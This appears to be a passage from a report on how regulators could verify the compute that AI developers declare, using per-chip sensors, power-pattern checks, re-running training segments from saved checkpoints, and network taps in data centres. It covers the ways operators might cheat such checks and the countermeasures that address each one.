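Baker and colleagues described three ways to use sensors to estimate a data centre's total compute use, which a regulator could then compare with the declared uses.

The simplest method is to count how many hours each chip was active, which an electricity meter on each server's power supply could measure. To convert those hours into operations, the regulator would need the chip's peak speed and would have to assume how efficiently the declared jobs ran, with the problems described in the previous section. If the manufacturer and the operator were in the same country and might be colluding, the regulator could check the peak speed by scanning the chip's circuits.

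A more ambitious method is to estimate operations from power, by multiplying the power at each moment by the number of operations the chip performs per joule. Baker and colleagues thought the error might be small if the regulator knew what kind of work the chip was doing. A power reading would then have several possible explanations, such as one number of operations for training and another for inference, and the operator would have to produce the results of one of them.

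Even then, the operator could underreport its work by misstating which server did which job. Suppose the readings are consistent with server 1 having done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and with server 2 having done 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 units of A on server 1 and 100 of B on server 2, but really do 200 units of B on server 1 and 200 of A on server 2, for a total of 400 units instead of the declared 200. The regulator could prevent this by accepting only declarations in which the jobs use both servers efficiently.

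The remaining method compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job, and accepts only the chip-hours that match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a similar check on one H200. Kimpson first recorded the chip's current while it was idle or doing permitted inference, then had a program flag anything that looked different. The program needed no examples of training, so it could still flag training that was disguised in a new way.

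It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a day when the operator alternated between declared inference and hidden training, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a real data centre would run a much wider variety of permitted jobs.

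The weak point is the original recording. If the regulator forgets to record a permitted job, the program may raise constant alarms when that job runs, which makes the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program may treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson suggested testing the program on known training runs, but this test did not expose every kind of corrupted recording.

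All three methods become more accurate with more sensors. Baker and colleagues thought that keeping errors small might require one sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. They considered outside sensors most suitable for rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share of compute. But with a million of the hypothetical chips, 0.08% of a year's compute would be enough to reach the EU threshold.

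### Re-running part of the declared work

Sensors can show how much work the chips did, but not whether a declared job took place. A developer could invent a job, or exaggerate the size of a real one, to explain operations it had used for something else. To check a declaration, the regulator can re-run randomly chosen parts of the job on its own chips.

During training, a developer regularly saves the model's parameters. The regulator starts from one saved version, trains on the declared data with the declared code, and checks that the result is close to the next saved version. The two versions may not match exactly, because training results can depend on the type of chip and on random variation in how the hardware runs. Baker and colleagues noted that in some training experiments, this random variation seemed small compared with the signs of cheating.

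Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model saved it every 1,000 steps. The run has a million steps, so there would be 1,000 segments, each taking about 25,000 chip-hours. A regulator with 1,000 similar chips could re-run one segment in about a day. Checking ten would take ten days and use 1% as much compute as the original run. If a quarter of the segments were false, the regulator would have a 94% chance of choosing at least one of them.

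The chance of detection is much lower if the developer hides all its undeclared training in one place. It could save the model, train it on 5 trillion undeclared tokens, and present the versions from before and after as consecutive checkpoints. Only one of the 1,000 declared segments would be false, and ten random checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the parameters.

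The developer could also declare misleading code. The code might appear to train a model while copying in parameters calculated earlier, or it might include useless calculations that the developer never ran, to make the job look larger. The regulator would have to inspect the code for these tricks. It could also require the training data to be in random order, so that the developer couldn't arrange it to produce a false result. But this rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own data as it learns. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that new ways to cheat were still possible, although any new method would have to get past many checks.

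### Whether the chips need to be trustworthy

Researchers disagree about whether verification needs new security features in AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari's results support adding them. O'Gara and colleagues proposed designs for these features, as did Petrie and Aarne. Baker and colleagues expected that chips with built-in security could eventually leave the smallest margins of error.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, recommends that researchers give much less priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. New chips take years to reach data centres, and it is extremely hard to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon,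 without altering the circuit layout. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

His system adds network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to existing data centres. It works as follows:

1. A tap on the link between a group of servers and the outside world calculates hashes of all the traffic. The regulator receives only the hashes.
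2. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of the jobs it belongs to.
3. The regulator later chooses some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Each side has its own computer there. Both check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared work and compare results. The system releases a result only if they agree.

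Neither side has to trust the other's computers. A glass splitter copies everything the tap sends to the regulator, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and check that no secrets have left the building. Inspectors from both sides can examine the splitter because it contains no electronics.

The system relies on physical security instead of trusted chips. Guards and cameras must ensure that nobody moves a tap or adds a hidden cable, because either could let the operator send data around the tap. Each side also needs at least one simple processor that it trusts, and the operator's calculations must be repeatable. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a draft design, and nobody has yet tested the complete system.

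A signed meter would require less supervision of the building than a tap, but the regulator would have to trust the chip's design, its manufacture and the secrecy of its key. Both approaches require the regulator to know where the chips are, because a tap cannot monitor an undeclared data centre, and the regulator would get no meter readings from one unless the operator cooperated.

Cankaya also argues that a training run's total FLOP would reveal too little. He is considering international agreements that might, for example, allow only approved models or ban certain uses, and an operation count could not verify either rule. The objection is weaker for the EU and California thresholds, because the number of operations is what the regulator needs to check. A domestic regulator may also be willing to trust Nvidia's chips, and might struggle to justify guards and isolated computer rooms just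 to check one number. Cankaya's case for avoiding trusted chips is much stronger for an agreement between the United States and China.

The two approaches could also work together. Re-running the declared work can confirm how many tokens the developer used and whether it used recomputation. The regulator could then calculate how many operations the meters should show, and the developer would have to explain any excess.

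Re-running could also expose a developer who trains on 20 trillion tokens but declares 15 trillion with full recomputation, a false claim that meters alone cannot detect. If the undeclared tokens were spread throughout the run, a regulator who started from one saved version of the model and trained on the declared data would not arrive at the next saved version.
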